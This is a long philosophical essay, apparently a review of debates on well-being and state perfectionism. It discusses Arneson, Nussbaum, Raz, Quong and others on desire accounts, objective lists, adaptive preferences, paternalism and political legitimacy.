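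The objection remains if people cannot reverse the trade, or if a government has to choose for them. Suppose two villages each have a clinic and a library that just meet the threshold. People in one would gladly give up their library for a better clinic, and people in the other would do the reverse. These trades are the only rebuilding the government can afford. They would make both villages better off in their own judgment, but the rule forbids them.

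How often this conflict arises depends on how close people are to the thresholds. If Ruth and Omar each began with 7 units of both goods, they could trade 2 units without either falling below a threshold. Ruth would end with 9 and 5, and Omar with 5 and 9. Only further trades would then cause a conflict. Nussbaum prefers demanding thresholds, which make the conflict more likely because people have less above the threshold to give up.

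A defender can also say that people should not be able to trade some capabilities. Votes are the best example. If poor citizens could sell their votes, each might gain from the sale, given what everyone else was doing. But a rich man who bought enough votes could change the law in his own favour, and the sellers might all end up worse off than if nobody had sold. Preferences also change over time, so young people who care nothing for their health may trade it away and then care about it very much at fifty.

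These are good reasons, but they concern how people's lives will go, so Kaplow can accept them. He measures well-being by what people experience, not by what they choose when badly informed. In his example, someone on a mountaintop wants to step forward for a better view, unaware that the footing is loose. Satisfying that wish would not make him better off. Kaplow also grants that theories about means have practical uses. A government that guarantees health and the right to vote because people usually regret losing them treats capabilities as reliable means to good lives, as Arneson does.

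To resist this, Nussbaum has to say that people may not trade away basic capabilities even when nobody would ever regret it. She can say this about the vote, because citizens who had sold their votes would have a lower status than those who had bought them. The claim is harder to make about a village library. The reply is a good defence of political equality and basic liberties but a weak defence of a fixed minimum for each of the ten capabilities on her list.

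Arneson cannot use the example of Ruth and Omar unchanged either, because Kaplow takes a person's well-being to depend on that person's mind, while Arneson relies on an objective list. If both goods are on that list, Ruth may be worse off after the trade even though she got what she wanted. Arneson would need an example in which people differ in what is good for them, not only in what they want. One of them could be a gifted musician who would gain far more from lessons than from another sports ground.

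### When capability theorists require functionings

Vallentyne observes that Sen and Nussbaum sometimes seem to want justice to secure certain very basic functionings, not just the opportunity for them. The distinction is no use for someone who cannot choose at all. A woman in a coma, for example, has the opportunity to be nourished only if somebody is going to feed her.

Children are the most important case. Nussbaum would have the state require them to attend school, because a child who stays away will grow into an adult with fewer capabilities. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Measuring Justice* describes the philosopher Colin Macleod's argument that both her approach and Rawls's give too central a role to assumptions about adult agency, and that this role must be rethought. The same review reports that Macleod, Harry Brighouse and Elaine Unterhalter all doubt that either theory alone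 can settle what educational opportunities children should have. If we have to decide what children will do all day, we can't appeal to their freedom to decline, so we have to ask which activities are good for them.

In *Capability Paternalism* (2014), Rutger Claassen examines the cases in which Nussbaum would have the state promote functionings, and argues that some of the reasons for these exceptions apply far more widely than she intends. He doubts that capability theorists can keep their promise to promote functionings only in exceptional cases.

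The exception for children could extend to adults. Children must read and exercise now so that they can do so later, but adults also lose abilities they do not use. Suppose a man has 6 for bodily health and loses a quarter of a unit every year that he takes no exercise. After four years he reaches the threshold of 5, and then he falls below it. If the state owes everyone at least 5 throughout their lives, it has the same kind of reason to get him to exercise as it has to send a child to school.

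Nussbaum could say that the man is responsible for his own decline and has no claim to help, but to be consistent she would have to say the same to Bert. She would do better to offer the man free rehabilitation whenever he wants it. As long as he could get his health back, he still has a real opportunity to be healthy, and the state need not interfere with how he lives.

This answer fails when the loss is permanent. If no operation could have saved Bert, the state could have kept him from falling below the threshold only by making him slow down before the crash.

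## Measuring a good life without relying on what people happen to want

A critic who says that the people of society A live badly needs a measure by which someone can be content and still have a poor life. The man who spends his evenings on slot-machine games wants to play them, and nobody stops him. If a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he wants, this man's life is going very well, and Arneson has no grounds for criticizing it.

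The measure also has to assess how good a life is for the person who lives it, which Arneson (1999), in *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, distinguishes from how morally admirable it is. A woman might devote herself to others and never do anything wrong, yet suffer horrible headaches, achieve nothing worthwhile and die young in agony. When we wish a friend's new baby a good life, we do not mean a life like hers.

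### Why Arneson gave up the desire account

In 1989 Arneson identified a person's welfare with the satisfaction of her fully informed preferences. He counted only preferences about her own advantage and weighted each by how much it matters to her. This account appeals to liberals because what is good for each person depends on her own view, not on that of a philosopher or official. Xian and Mao (2026), in *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism*, describe three problems that led him to abandon it.

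Adaptive preferences are one problem for the desire account. Sen had written of landless labourers who think only of the next meal and servants who hope for a few hours' rest. If they have learned to want no more than they can get, the desire account implies that they are doing well. Arneson first hoped to avoid this implication with his full-information condition, which asks what people would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. He supposed that oppressed people fail to want freedom or education mainly because they cannot think clearly about their situation. But an injustice might damage someone so badly that she would endorse her meagre desires even then. Arneson conceded that her life would then count as good on the desire account.

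Another problem case is a man in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* who is intelligent and has unusual mathematical skills, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Rawls accepted that counting grass was this man's good. Xian and Mao treat the example as a problem about false beliefs, but the man need not be wrong about any fact. He may know what he could achieve in mathematics and what other people get from friendship, and still prefer to count grass. He is a harder case for the desire account than someone who is ignorant, because more information would not change what he wants.

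The example will not persuade anyone who shares Rawls's view of the grass counter, but Arneson uses it to draw a useful distinction. A person can have the right to decide how to live and still be mistaken about which life would be best for him. Some people who hesitate to call the grass counter's life poor may only be reluctant to interfere with him.

The third problem was that many desires are not about one's own life. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to be cured. The two never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit's ever hearing of it. Parfit gets what he wanted, but it is hard to believe that this makes his own life go better. Counting only desires about one's own life would still include a soldier's desire to die to save his comrades, and dying does not seem to benefit him. We also cannot let each person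 decide which of her desires bear on her well-being, because she would already need an idea of well-being, which the desire account was supposed to supply.

This last problem is less damaging than the other two. Heathwood, who defends the desire account, argues that it can accommodate self-sacrificial desires. Arneson also admits that an objective list does not remove the problem entirely. If the list includes the satisfaction of a person's most important desires, we still have to say which desires count, though only for that item.

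### A planner who can change what people want

In *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006), Arneson considers a planner who can change what people want as well as what they get. If only satisfied desires matter, giving people easily satisfied desires is as good as satisfying the ones they already have.

Suppose that 1,000 girls in a district want to go to secondary school. A school would cost 2 million dollars, and a campaign to persuade them that girls have no use for schooling would cost 20,000. If either policy succeeded, no girl would have an unsatisfied desire for schooling, but the campaign would leave 1.98 million dollars more for satisfying other desires. On the desire account, the planner should therefore choose the campaign. So the account can give a government a reason to create adaptive preferences, in addition to overlooking those that already exist. Real planners have some power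 to change what people want, since schools, advertisers and AI systems that recommend what to watch all influence desires.

A defender could again appeal to full information, since most girls who knew what schooling offers would want it. But we can imagine a change in desires that no information would undo. Elena wants to finish a history of her village, see her daughter settled, and stay close to her brother, with weights of 50, 30 and 20. She will never finish the history, but the rest will go as she hopes, so she scores 50 out of 100 on the desire account. A pill would replace these commitments with equally strong desires for hot tea, a warm room and a view of the street, which she can have every day. Nothing she later learned would weaken the new desires. The pill would raise her score to 100, so on the desire account she would be foolish to refuse it.

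Elena does not want to take the pill, and a defender can count that against taking it. But once she has taken it, the wish is gone, and decades of satisfied desires would outweigh one that she held for an afternoon. The defender could instead count only the desires she has before the change. That would protect Elena, but it gives no guidance about a newborn, who has no commitments yet and whose parents and teachers will shape most of those she develops.

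Another option is to ask what Elena wants for her life as a whole. Social scientists do something like this when they ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that measuring well-being by life satisfaction is a type of desire account, the "global desire theory". After taking the pill, Elena would say that she was entirely satisfied with her life, but beforehand she would have been appalled by it. Both judgements are hers, so the desire account needs a further reason to prefer one.

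In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), Rawls called someone a "bare person" if she was ready to take up new convictions, and to abandon her attachments and loyalties, whenever this promised her greater satisfaction. Such a person would have no reason to refuse the pill. But Elena wants her daughter to be settled because she loves her, and satisfying a desire for tea is no substitute for that.

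Rawls concluded that a theory of justice should not compare people by their overall satisfaction, whereas Arneson looks for a better account of well-being. The pill example does not show which of them is right, and a variant of it raises a problem for an objective account. Suppose another pill would make Elena lose interest in her village and her family and turn her into a brilliant mathematician. If achievement makes her life better whatever she cares about now, a large enough achievement seems to justify this pill too. Arneson could reply that love and autonomy are also on his list, so she would lose something by taking it. But a large enough achievement could outweigh that loss, and many people would think Elena's present commitments should count for more than this allows.

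### Objective lists and the endorsement constraint

The philosopher L. W. Sumner objected that an objective list is not yet a theory of well-being, since someone who thinks well-being depends on our attitudes could draw up much the same list. Arneson answers that the two lists would differ in status. If people stopped caring about knowledge even under good conditions, Sumner would have to remove it, but Arneson would keep it because he thinks it belongs on the list for the reasons that make it valuable, whether or not people care about it.

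Many philosophers accept that some things are objectively good but add an endorsement constraint, the claim that nothing makes a person's life better unless that person values it. Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, wrote that "no life goes better by being led from the outside". Dworkin gave the example of a misanthrope whom other people love, and held that their love does nothing for his life if he thinks it worthless.

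Dworkin contrasted two views of what endorsement does. On the "additive" view, love is already good for a misanthrope and would be better if he valued it. On the "constitutive" view, which Dworkin accepted, love adds nothing to his life until he values it. James Griffin reached a similar constraint from the desire account. A fully informed version of me might want me to study quantum physics, but Griffin thought that studying it would not benefit me until I actually wanted to. Dworkin's constraint concerns what a person judges to be good, while Griffin's concerns what she desires. These can differ. In *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*, Sládeček (2021) points out that an adult can recognise the value of Shakespeare's plays without wanting to spend any time on them.

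Thomas Hurka, a perfectionist, distinguished a strong and a weak version of the endorsement constraint. On the strong version, an activity has no value for someone who does not endorse it. On the weak version, it has some value without endorsement and more with it. Suppose someone endorses watching television, which is worth 2 to him, but not reading philosophy, which would be worth 10 if he endorsed it. On the strong version, reading philosophy is worth 0 to him, so getting him to switch to it leaves him 2 worse off. On the weak version, it might be worth 6, so he gains 4. This is why Hurka thinks only the strong version could support state neutrality. According to Sládeček, Hurka reads Kymlicka as holding the weak version, although Kymlicka's own words sound much more like the strong one.

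Hurka considers the strong version absurd. Sládeček illustrates this with Kafka, Wittgenstein and the painter Francis Bacon, who were dissatisfied with works that other people regard as masterpieces. But these examples show only that a work can be excellent when its author thinks otherwise, not that producing it made the author's life better, which is what the constraint denies.

### Samantha's poem

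Arneson addresses that point with his main example. Samantha has written an excellent poem but denies that it has any value or makes her life better. She bases this on "a shallow and silly aesthetic theory" that she has accepted without thinking about it. Arneson argues that such a poor reason cannot cancel what the poem adds to her life. He grants that she would be even better off if she took pride in it, as the additive view implies.

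Arneson asks us to compare two lives that are identical except that one includes writing excellent poetry. He expects most people to judge the life with poetry better for the poet herself, not just for literature, even if she sees nothing in her poems. He also suggests why the endorsement constraint, the view that something can improve a person's life only if she values it, seems plausible. People usually get more out of things they value, and it is easy to mistake this psychological fact for a truth about what well-being is.

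A milder constraint would require only some positive attitude toward a good, not a considered judgement that it is valuable. Arneson tests this by changing the example. Samantha now loves someone who loves her in return, but she is a Stoic who believes that attachments make a life worse, so she neither endorses the relationship nor wants it. She gets plenty of pleasure and contentment from other sources. Even the milder constraint implies that the relationship does not benefit her, which Arneson finds very hard to believe.

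Samantha's pleasure from other sources matters to the argument because without it we might judge her life poor simply for being joyless. Arneson thinks a correct list would probably include some forms of subjective satisfaction, and would require a minimum of it before a life could count as satisfactory overall. Samantha can reach that minimum without any positive attitude toward her poetry or her relationship. Arneson concludes that wanting or enjoying a thing is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to make one's life better.

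The examples work better against Dworkin than as support for this sweeping conclusion. They show that a person can hold a wrong theory about her life without losing what she has. But Samantha loves her partner, and she presumably cared about finding the right words when she wrote the poem, so she is engaged with both goods even though she denies their value. Without that engagement, the verdict is much less clear. Parfit held that knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty have no value for someone who takes no pleasure in them. A man who sits through a hundred concerts, bored and longing to leave, may have gained nothing from the music, and Samantha's case gives us no reason to think otherwise.

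### Goods a person would reject on reflection

Xian and Mao propose a compromise. They think Arneson relies on people's attitudes more than he admits, because he defines autonomy as pursuing goals that one has adopted after reflective scrutiny. This criticism isn't decisive, because a list of goods can include pleasure, which also involves an attitude, without making it a condition for every other good. But their proposal doesn't depend on the criticism.

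They keep the objective list but add that an item contributes to a person's well-being only if she would not rationally reject it on reflection. She need not want it, or even have an opinion about it. Her rejection counts only if she would still make it without ignorance, distorted thinking or unexamined prejudices. Samantha's poem still benefits her because her rejection of it depends on a theory of art she accepted without reflection. But if someone knows a good well and sincerely concludes that it has no place in her life, it does not benefit her.

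On this view, whether friendship would benefit the grass counter depends on why he has no friends. If he has never thought much about friendship, he has not rejected it, so it would make his life better. Xian and Mao agree with Arneson about this case. But if he has had friends, understands what other people see in friendship, and has decided after careful thought that it means nothing to him, it would not benefit him. Knowledge and achievement would not benefit him either if he has rejected them in the same way.

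Suppose friendship, knowledge and achievement could each add 25 to the grass counter's life, and he gets 10 from the pleasure of counting. On Arneson's view, he has 10 out of a possible 85. On the revised view, he has 10 out of 10. His rejection of the three goods has removed everything that could have improved his life. It hasn't made counting grass more valuable, since counting was never on the list. Xian and Mao accept a similar consequence for justice, that someone who rationally rejects a good is not disadvantaged by going without it.

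This would protect the careful grass counter from Arneson's criticism but not the man with the slot-machine games. He drifted into his pastime because of his neighbours and the advertising, and he has never rejected friendship or learning. The complaint about society A would still hold for everyone like him. It would fail only for people who had considered better pursuits and turned them down, who are probably few.

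It is harder to say what makes a rejection rational. Xian and Mao want a procedural standard, which examines how a person reached her view and not whether the view is correct. Otherwise they would need a theory of which reasons are good ones, and everything would again depend on the objective list. But they also count the Stoic Samantha's rejection of love as irrational because it rests on "a mistaken philosophical belief", which is a reason that a procedural standard does not allow. If she has studied Stoicism for years and still accepts it, her relationship does not benefit her on their view, and Arneson's example is as much of a problem for them as it was for Dworkin.

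### Nussbaum's standard for adaptive preferences

Nussbaum does not measure how well whole lives go, but she needs some standard for discounting adaptive preferences. The standard cannot be whether people have adjusted to what is possible, because that adjustment is often good. Her example is a child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird. To distinguish him from the women she met in Andhra Pradesh, who had no electricity or teachers and did not mind, she needs an account of what people are entitled to expect. She accepts this. If habit has led someone not to want an item on her list, that preference does not count when a society makes its choices, though an equally habitual preference for the item does.

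Terlazzo argues that this standard keeps Nussbaum a perfectionist. Her argument rests partly on what Nussbaum calls internal capability, the developed ability that people need in addition to outward opportunity. In Terlazzo's example, someone brought up to think only of her own interests may have many people around her to care about, but she is not really able to care about them while she sees no value in doing so. If that is right, people must value some items on Nussbaum's list before they have the corresponding capabilities and can freely decline to use them. Terlazzo therefore reconstructs Nussbaum's concept of adaptive preferences as failures of internal capability that prevent people from valuing the listed items properly.

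This has an awkward result. Suppose two women both believe, after years of thought, that women should not go to school. One grew up with a school open to her and the other did not. Nussbaum could discount both preferences for their content, which would be openly perfectionist. Or she could discount only the preference that began in deprivation. Then the woman who had no school could never make her opinion count unless she changed it, however long she reflected and whatever opportunities she later had. The state would still treat the other woman as an authority on her own good.

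Terlazzo distinguishes two kinds of respect that a state owes its citizens. The state shows "primary recognition respect" by letting them live by their own convictions, and Nussbaum's theory meets this requirement because it forces nobody to use a capability. The state shows "secondary recognition respect" by treating them as authorities on their own good, and Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum's theory fails to meet this requirement. It is a separate question whether a state wrongs people when it denies them that authority.

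Nussbaum has a partial reply. A state can guarantee the vote to a woman who doesn't want it without judging whether she is right, because equal citizenship is reason enough. For entitlements like this one, Nussbaum can ignore people's preferences without criticising them. But she also calls preferences that conflict with her list "corrupt and mistaken", and equal citizenship does not justify that criticism. To call a preference mistaken, she has to claim that what the person wants is worth less, or what they reject is worth more, than they believe. Arneson makes the same kind of claim about the grass counter. Nussbaum makes it about fewer things, since she needs to show only that ten capabilities are worth having.

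Terlazzo sketches an alternative that avoids the claim. A preference is adaptive if the person would be very unlikely to keep it after reflecting on it in better circumstances. A list like Nussbaum's could then be used to identify conditions that tend to prevent people from working out what they want, without implying that anyone who rejects an item is wrong. The test works well for a girl who has never seen an educated woman. But it cannot help the person whose injuries would persist in any circumstances, and it would not support Arneson's objection to society A. The man with the slot-machine games already lives in good circumstances, and he might well decide to keep playing after reflecting on how he spends his evenings.

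### What is on the list, and how much each item counts

We can use an objective measure to judge that someone is wasting their time only if we know which goods are on its list. Arneson would include whatever we have the strongest reason to regard as valuable. This criterion gives us a way to argue about an item but doesn't settle whether it belongs on the list.

Whether a list of human goods includes pleasure can affect how we compare lives. Hurka argued that endorsing a worthless activity adds nothing to its value, so a person loses nothing if he has to give it up. Sládeček replies that the person loses the enjoyment, which counts as a loss unless we exclude enjoyment from the list. Suppose we score lives from 0 to 10 on friendship, knowledge and achievement. Rosa has 8, 3 and 5, while the grass counter has 0, 2 and 0. She scores higher on all three, so we can rank her life above his without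 deciding how much each good counts. But if we add pleasure, and he has 9 to her 5, we can rank her life higher only by judging that her friendship, knowledge and achievement outweigh his greater pleasure. Most people would probably agree that they do, but that judgement depends on weights that a list of goods alone does not provide.

Other comparisons are much closer. Karim has 4 for friendship, 8 for knowledge and 5 for achievement. If the three items count equally, his total is 17 and Rosa's is 16. If friendship counts double, she has 24 and he has 21. Her life scores higher whenever friendship counts for more than 1.25 times as much as knowledge, and it is hard to imagine an argument precise enough to show whether it does. We may have to say that neither life is better and that they are not exactly equal.

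It may also be wrong to use the same weights for everyone. Xian and Mao observe that continued life is worth far more to a healthy young man than to a terminally ill patient in severe pain. They infer that we have to judge a good from the standpoint of a reasonable person in the same circumstances as the person whose good it is. Arneson could accept the observation without the inference, since an objective theory can take the patient's pain and prognosis into account. But he would then need to say how the value of each good varies with such facts, which a single table of weights can't show.

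An objective list makes it easier to compare people than the desire account does. Nobody can readily tell whether Rosa wants her friends more strongly than Karim wants his books, but an outsider can often find out whether someone has close friends or understands much about the world. Arneson's priority principle, however, requires more than a ranking, because it depends on how much each person would gain. Suppose we know only that one life is poor, another middling and a third good. Scores of 20, 50 and 70 fit that ranking, and so do scores of 20, 25 and 70. Moving someone from the poor life to the middling one achieves three-fifths of the improvement from the poor life to the good one under the first set of scores, but only a tenth under the second.

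This uncertainty does not affect the comparison between societies A and B, because people in B are better off in some respects and worse off in none. It does matter when a government has to choose between a school that would give pupils closer friendships and one that would teach them more. The government cannot use Arneson's principle to rank the two schools until someone has decided how much friendship is worth compared with knowledge.

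## Whether promoting good lives disrespects or endangers citizens

Even if the citizens of society B live better than those of society A, a government might be wrong to turn A into B for that reason. Political liberals say it would exceed its legitimate authority or insult citizens who live differently. Others think it is too dangerous to let governments try.

### Raz's liberal perfectionism

Early defenders of neutrality were reacting against the idea that a state should lead all its citizens toward one complete way of life. Lowry (2011) observes in *Perfectionism for Neutralists* that few if any perfectionists now want such a state.

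In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that autonomy, or directing one's own life, is central to a valuable life, and that the state should promote it. Autonomy requires more than freedom from interference. Raz imagines a woman on an island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her. She makes important choices all day, but they all concern staying alive, so she has no chance to make anything of her life.

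Raz thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. He regards a murderer who acts autonomously as worse, if anything, than one who does not. The state therefore has no duty to keep worthless options open. Raz argues that it should offer many good options instead of one because many incompatible ways of life are good, each with virtues that the others leave no room for. If only one way of life were good, his principle would not require the state to offer any others. His case for a tolerant society depends on two claims that many citizens reject, one about autonomy and one about the variety of good lives.

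Raz also limits the means a state may use. Billingham (2017) explains in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism* that Raz would let the state coerce people only to prevent harm, and would otherwise have it promote good lives by funding or providing valuable options. Nussbaum thinks a government that followed Raz would wrong people who live under the direction of a church, even though it would not stop anyone from living that way.

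### Ranking citizens without coercing them

Nussbaum (2011), in *Perfectionist Liberalism and Political Liberalism*, starts from the idea that a state owes its citizens equal respect, which requires treating each citizen as an end but doesn't require admiring them all equally. Many citizens believe that scripture or a religious authority should direct their lives. If a state adopted Raz's ideal as its foundation, its officials would declare every day that these citizens were mistaken about what matters most. The citizens could worship as before, but their government would have publicly ranked them below people who shared the official view. Nussbaum calls this "expressive subordination".

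Nussbaum compares a state that promotes a view of the good life to one with an established church. In 1785, Virginia considered a tax to support the Anglican Church. As Nussbaum describes the proposal, citizens of other denominations could have redirected their payments to their own churches, so nobody would have had to support a religion they rejected. James Madison still objected that the tax denied citizens an equal footing. In *Lynch v. Donnelly* (1984), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor of the US Supreme Court wrote that a government that endorses a religion tells everyone else that they are outsiders. Nussbaum draws from O'Connor's opinion the test of whether an objective observer who knew the history and context would see a policy as a public statement of approval or disapproval.

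Telling friends that they are wasting their lives can be a way of taking them seriously. Nussbaum gives two reasons why a government cannot do the same. A friend can judge when and how to raise the subject, whereas a government speaks to millions of people it does not know. A government also controls much of what happens to them. If it announces that Christianity is the best religion, people of other faiths can expect its laws and appointments to reflect that opinion.

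Nussbaum's preferred state might adopt many of the same policies as Raz's. It would make sure that people could leave a religious community and that children learned about other ways to live. But officials would defend these policies by saying that citizens must be free to live by their own convictions, without adding that self-directed lives are better. Nussbaum thinks an Amish farmer could accept that reason. A public school teacher could tell pupils that evidence and argument are essential in science and politics, but not that they should live by reason instead of faith.

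Because the policies may be so alike, Nussbaum's objection depends on how insulting the perfectionist's reason is. The comparison with an established church is convincing for an ideal that condemns the way people understand their whole lives, but less convincing for more limited judgements. Suppose a town funds evening choirs because singing with friends is a better use of time than playing slot-machine games alone. A man who plays the games may be annoyed, but he has never thought of them as part of who he is, so an observer would hardly conclude that the town had made him a second-class citizen. A Puritan has more cause to feel insulted by Nussbaum's claim that human dignity requires the opportunity to play than this man has to feel insulted by the choirs. Most of the changes that would turn society A into society B are closer to funding choirs than to establishing a church.

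### Respect for persons and for their beliefs

Nussbaum insists that the state owes respect to persons and not to their doctrines. But she argues that the state still may not call a doctrine wrong, because people's convictions are so deeply rooted in their search for meaning that a government cannot disparage the convictions without demeaning the people.

This answer has difficulty with racists. A white supremacist's beliefs may be as central to his identity as a monk's are to his, yet Nussbaum would allow the state to condemn doctrines that deny people's equality. If condemning someone's deepest beliefs always disrespects him, the state disrespects the racist, who has the same human dignity as anyone else. If it doesn't always, the state might also be able to tell other people that they live badly while still respecting them. Nussbaum can say that the two cases differ because a state cannot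 treat its citizens as equals without rejecting racism. That explains why the state must condemn the racist's beliefs, but not how it respects him while doing so.

Some perfectionists argue that a state respects citizens through the way it makes decisions. Committee members do not insult a colleague if they hear her out and answer her arguments before voting against her. Similarly, a judge can respect the losing party by considering his evidence and giving reasons for her ruling. On this view, the state could promote good lives without disrespecting those who disagree, as long as it gave them a fair hearing.

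The Virginia tax shows that a fair hearing is not enough. Even if every Baptist and Quaker in the state had spoken against it, received a careful answer and lost the vote, Madison's complaint would have been just as strong, because the law would still have placed Anglicans above everyone else. But the examples of the judge and the committee show that people can lose a decision without being insulted. Nussbaum therefore has to show, for each policy, that it lowers the standing of those who disagree with it, not merely that they disagree.

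### Who counts as reasonable

Political liberals want principles that all reasonable citizens can accept, though not necessarily all citizens, so the meaning of "reasonable" matters a great deal. Rawls mostly uses the word in an ethical sense, for people who offer others fair terms of cooperation and keep to them. But when he defines a reasonable doctrine, he adds intellectual standards. The doctrine should cover the main aspects of life in a more or less consistent way, give guidance when values conflict, and normally belong to a tradition that changes slowly in response to reasons.

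Nussbaum thinks these intellectual standards lead the state back to ranking its citizens. They would probably exclude astrology and might exclude much of Christianity. On her reading, the doctrine of the Trinity requires believers to accept a contradiction in order to humble the intellect. She would drop the standards and call a doctrine reasonable if someone who respects others as equals can hold it, however little sense it makes.

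Wall (2014), in *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect*, draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that an adequate account of respect has to refer to how people form their beliefs, so Rawls was right to include intellectual standards. Once respect is compatible with such standards, he concludes, perfectionists can offer an attractive account of it too.

Suppose two citizens object to a policy of encouraging friendship. One is a hermit whose religious order has reflected on solitude for centuries. The other has read in a horoscope that people born in March should avoid company. On Nussbaum's definition, both objections count as long as both citizens respect others as equals. If respecting people includes responding to them as reasoners, telling the second man that his reason is a bad one does not seem to insult him. But that reply does not answer the hermit. Wall's approach gives a state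 more room to overrule careless objections, but it does not by itself justify overruling people who have thought hard about how to live.

Wall also points out that one cost of political liberalism is that the state may be barred from enforcing the best principles of justice because some reasonable citizen can reject them. This becomes more likely the more people we count as reasonable, so the problem is greater for Nussbaum because she counts a great many.

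The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin thought women would bear much of this burden. She believed that most religions and traditional cultures were fundamentally sexist, and that Rawls asked too little of them when he required them only to accept women as equal citizens. Nussbaum considers this the best argument against Rawls's kind of liberalism. She grants that a state that cannot attack sexism in every area of life will probably overcome degrading stereotypes more slowly. But she replies that most religions have changed along with the cultures around them, and that a government has no authority to decide who may be a priest or what happens after death. This is a good reason for governments to stay out of theology, but women would probably still have to live with degrading stereotypes for longer.

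### Manipulation and paternalism

Jonathan Quong, a defender of political liberalism, raises objections that apply to state support for choirs as well as churches. Billingham examines his argument that perfectionist subsidies manipulate people even though they don't force anyone to do anything. Suppose a government takes 20 dollars from each citizen and uses the money to cut the price of a concert ticket from 30 dollars to 10. Before the tax, a woman with 30 dollars could buy a ticket or spend the money on something else. Afterwards she has 10 dollars, which will still buy a ticket but very little else. She would have preferred to keep her money, and the government has deliberately changed her situation to steer her toward the concert. This counts as manipulation on the account Quong takes from Robert Nozick.

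The argument assumes that she was entitled to keep the 20 dollars. Raz denies this, because he thinks citizens owe one another an adequate range of good options and the tax collects what they owe. As Billingham notes, this reply works only if people would lack adequate options without the subsidy, so it would help little in society A, where everyone already has good options and many ignore them. Arneson would need his broader premise that people owe one another help in leading good lives, which Quong would reject.

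Quong also objects that such policies are paternalistic. He defines an act as paternalistic if it aims to improve someone's life and is motivated partly by a negative judgement about that person's ability to do so herself. He thinks a state that treats adults this way denies them the status of people who can form and pursue their own plans. Matthew Kramer replies that a government offering a subsidy is like a shopkeeper setting prices, since both respond to how people tend to behave and neither implies that anyone is incompetent. Billingham rejects the comparison because Quong's definition covers judgements about people's tendencies. A government fits that definition if it changes prices for people's own good because it expects them to choose badly otherwise.

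Arneson cannot deny that he makes a negative judgement about the man with the slot-machine games, but this leaves open how serious a wrong it is to act on that judgement. Billingham adapts an example from Quong in which a woman offers to take her boyfriend to his favourite restaurant if he finishes a paper, because she expects him to watch football instead. Her offer is paternalistic by Quong's definition, but few people would feel that it attacked their moral status. Governments have less excuse for such offers because they know their citizens less well and pay with the citizens' own money. Even so, the example suggests that mild paternalism needs only a modest justification.

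The objection is weakest when the policy concerns children, as the choice of curriculum in society A did, because thinking that a seven-year-old cannot yet plan her own education does not insult her.

Quong allows one kind of policy for adults, the provision of public goods, which markets undersupply even when everyone chooses sensibly. He thinks that few perfectionist policies qualify, since theatres and galleries can charge for admission. But life in society B is better partly because of its public culture, which nobody can buy alone. Suppose everyone in a street would like neighbours to visit one another in the evenings, but each stays at home because the others do. A government could help them without doubting anyone's judgement. It could not do so if they preferred to stay at home, so this exception does not cover policies for people who are content to live badly.

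### The argument from legitimacy

A policy might be illegitimate even if it insulted nobody. Political liberals hold that a policy is legitimate only if all reasonable citizens can accept it, and reasonable citizens disagree about which activities are valuable in themselves. On this view, a state that chooses policies by judging which activities are valuable acts without legitimate authority.

In *The Capabilities Approach and Political Liberalism*, Arneson (2020) reviews the debate over this argument and concludes that we should drop political liberalism, whether or not we accept the capabilities approach. He thinks a "modest, common-sense perfectionism" fits well with that approach. In *Capabilitarianism*, Ingrid Robeyns also rejects Nussbaum's claim that every political theory based on capabilities should endorse political liberalism.

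If Nussbaum followed Arneson's advice, she could keep her list of ten capabilities and would no longer need to narrow the disputed items. She could say plainly that the state protects play because play makes people's lives better. But she would have to give up the hope that a Puritan could endorse the whole list from within his own religion.

The legitimacy argument seems to require a difference between disagreement about the good and disagreement about justice. Rawls attributes reasonable disagreement to causes such as complicated evidence, vague concepts, different life experiences, and the difficulty of weighing competing considerations. These affect judgements about justice too. Thoughtful people disagree about whether a just society gives everyone enough or gives priority to the worse off, and libertarians think both views take too much from taxpayers. That dispute looks at least as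 deep as any about whether friendship improves a life.

A libertarian might regard everyone as his equal and keep all his agreements, but think it is theft to tax him for other people's recreation. If a state may not act on principles that a reasonable citizen rejects, his objection seems to rule out part of Nussbaum's list. Other citizens will reject other principles, so under this rule the state could enforce hardly anything.

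A political liberal could say that the libertarian is unreasonable because he refuses fair terms of cooperation. But this makes agreement among reasonable citizens partly a matter of definition, and perfectionists can define "reasonable" too. Quong acknowledges this step, and holds that a state must justify its laws to the imaginary citizens of a well-ordered liberal society, not to the real citizens of ours. Billingham responds that a perfectionist could imagine citizens who also accept that some ways of life are better than others, and then justify perfectionist laws to all of them. He allows that Quong's definition might be shown to be better, but argues that Quong has not shown this.

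Another reply is that people who disagree about justice at least share some premises, such as the equality of citizens, while people who disagree about the good life, such as a monk and an atheist, may share none. This is true of only some disputes. People who disagree about whether a town should build a concert hall or a sports ground may all value skill, enjoyment and company. Nussbaum and the libertarian both believe in equality, but they mean such different things by it that sharing the premise does little to resolve their disagreement about justice.

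A better reply is that the state cannot avoid taking a position on justice. However much people disagree, it has to decide who owns what and which acts to punish, but it doesn't have to decide how people should spend their evenings. Disagreement about justice therefore need not stop the state from governing. This reply also implies that a state may sometimes enforce principles that reasonable citizens reject, so legitimacy cannot strictly require that all of them accept its principles. The state still has a good reason to avoid unnecessary disputes. That reason will be decisive in some cases, but a change that raised people's lives from 20 to 70 could outweigh it.

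Arneson is therefore right to reject the legitimacy argument in its strict form, but this does not refute Nussbaum's argument from respect. She says that disagreement alone gives us no reason to refrain from forcing people to agree, which is why she begins with respect. When the state taxes the libertarian, it implies that he is wrong about taxation, whereas a state founded on Raz's ideal would imply that a nun had given her life to something inferior. The nun has a complaint that the libertarian lacks, even if the two disputes are equally deep.

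### Neutrality as a safeguard

People who see nothing disrespectful in promoting good lives may still not trust governments to do it. A modern state has armed forces, police and vast sums of money, and rulers have often oppressed people in the name of virtue or true religion. Neutrality would remove one motive for such oppression.

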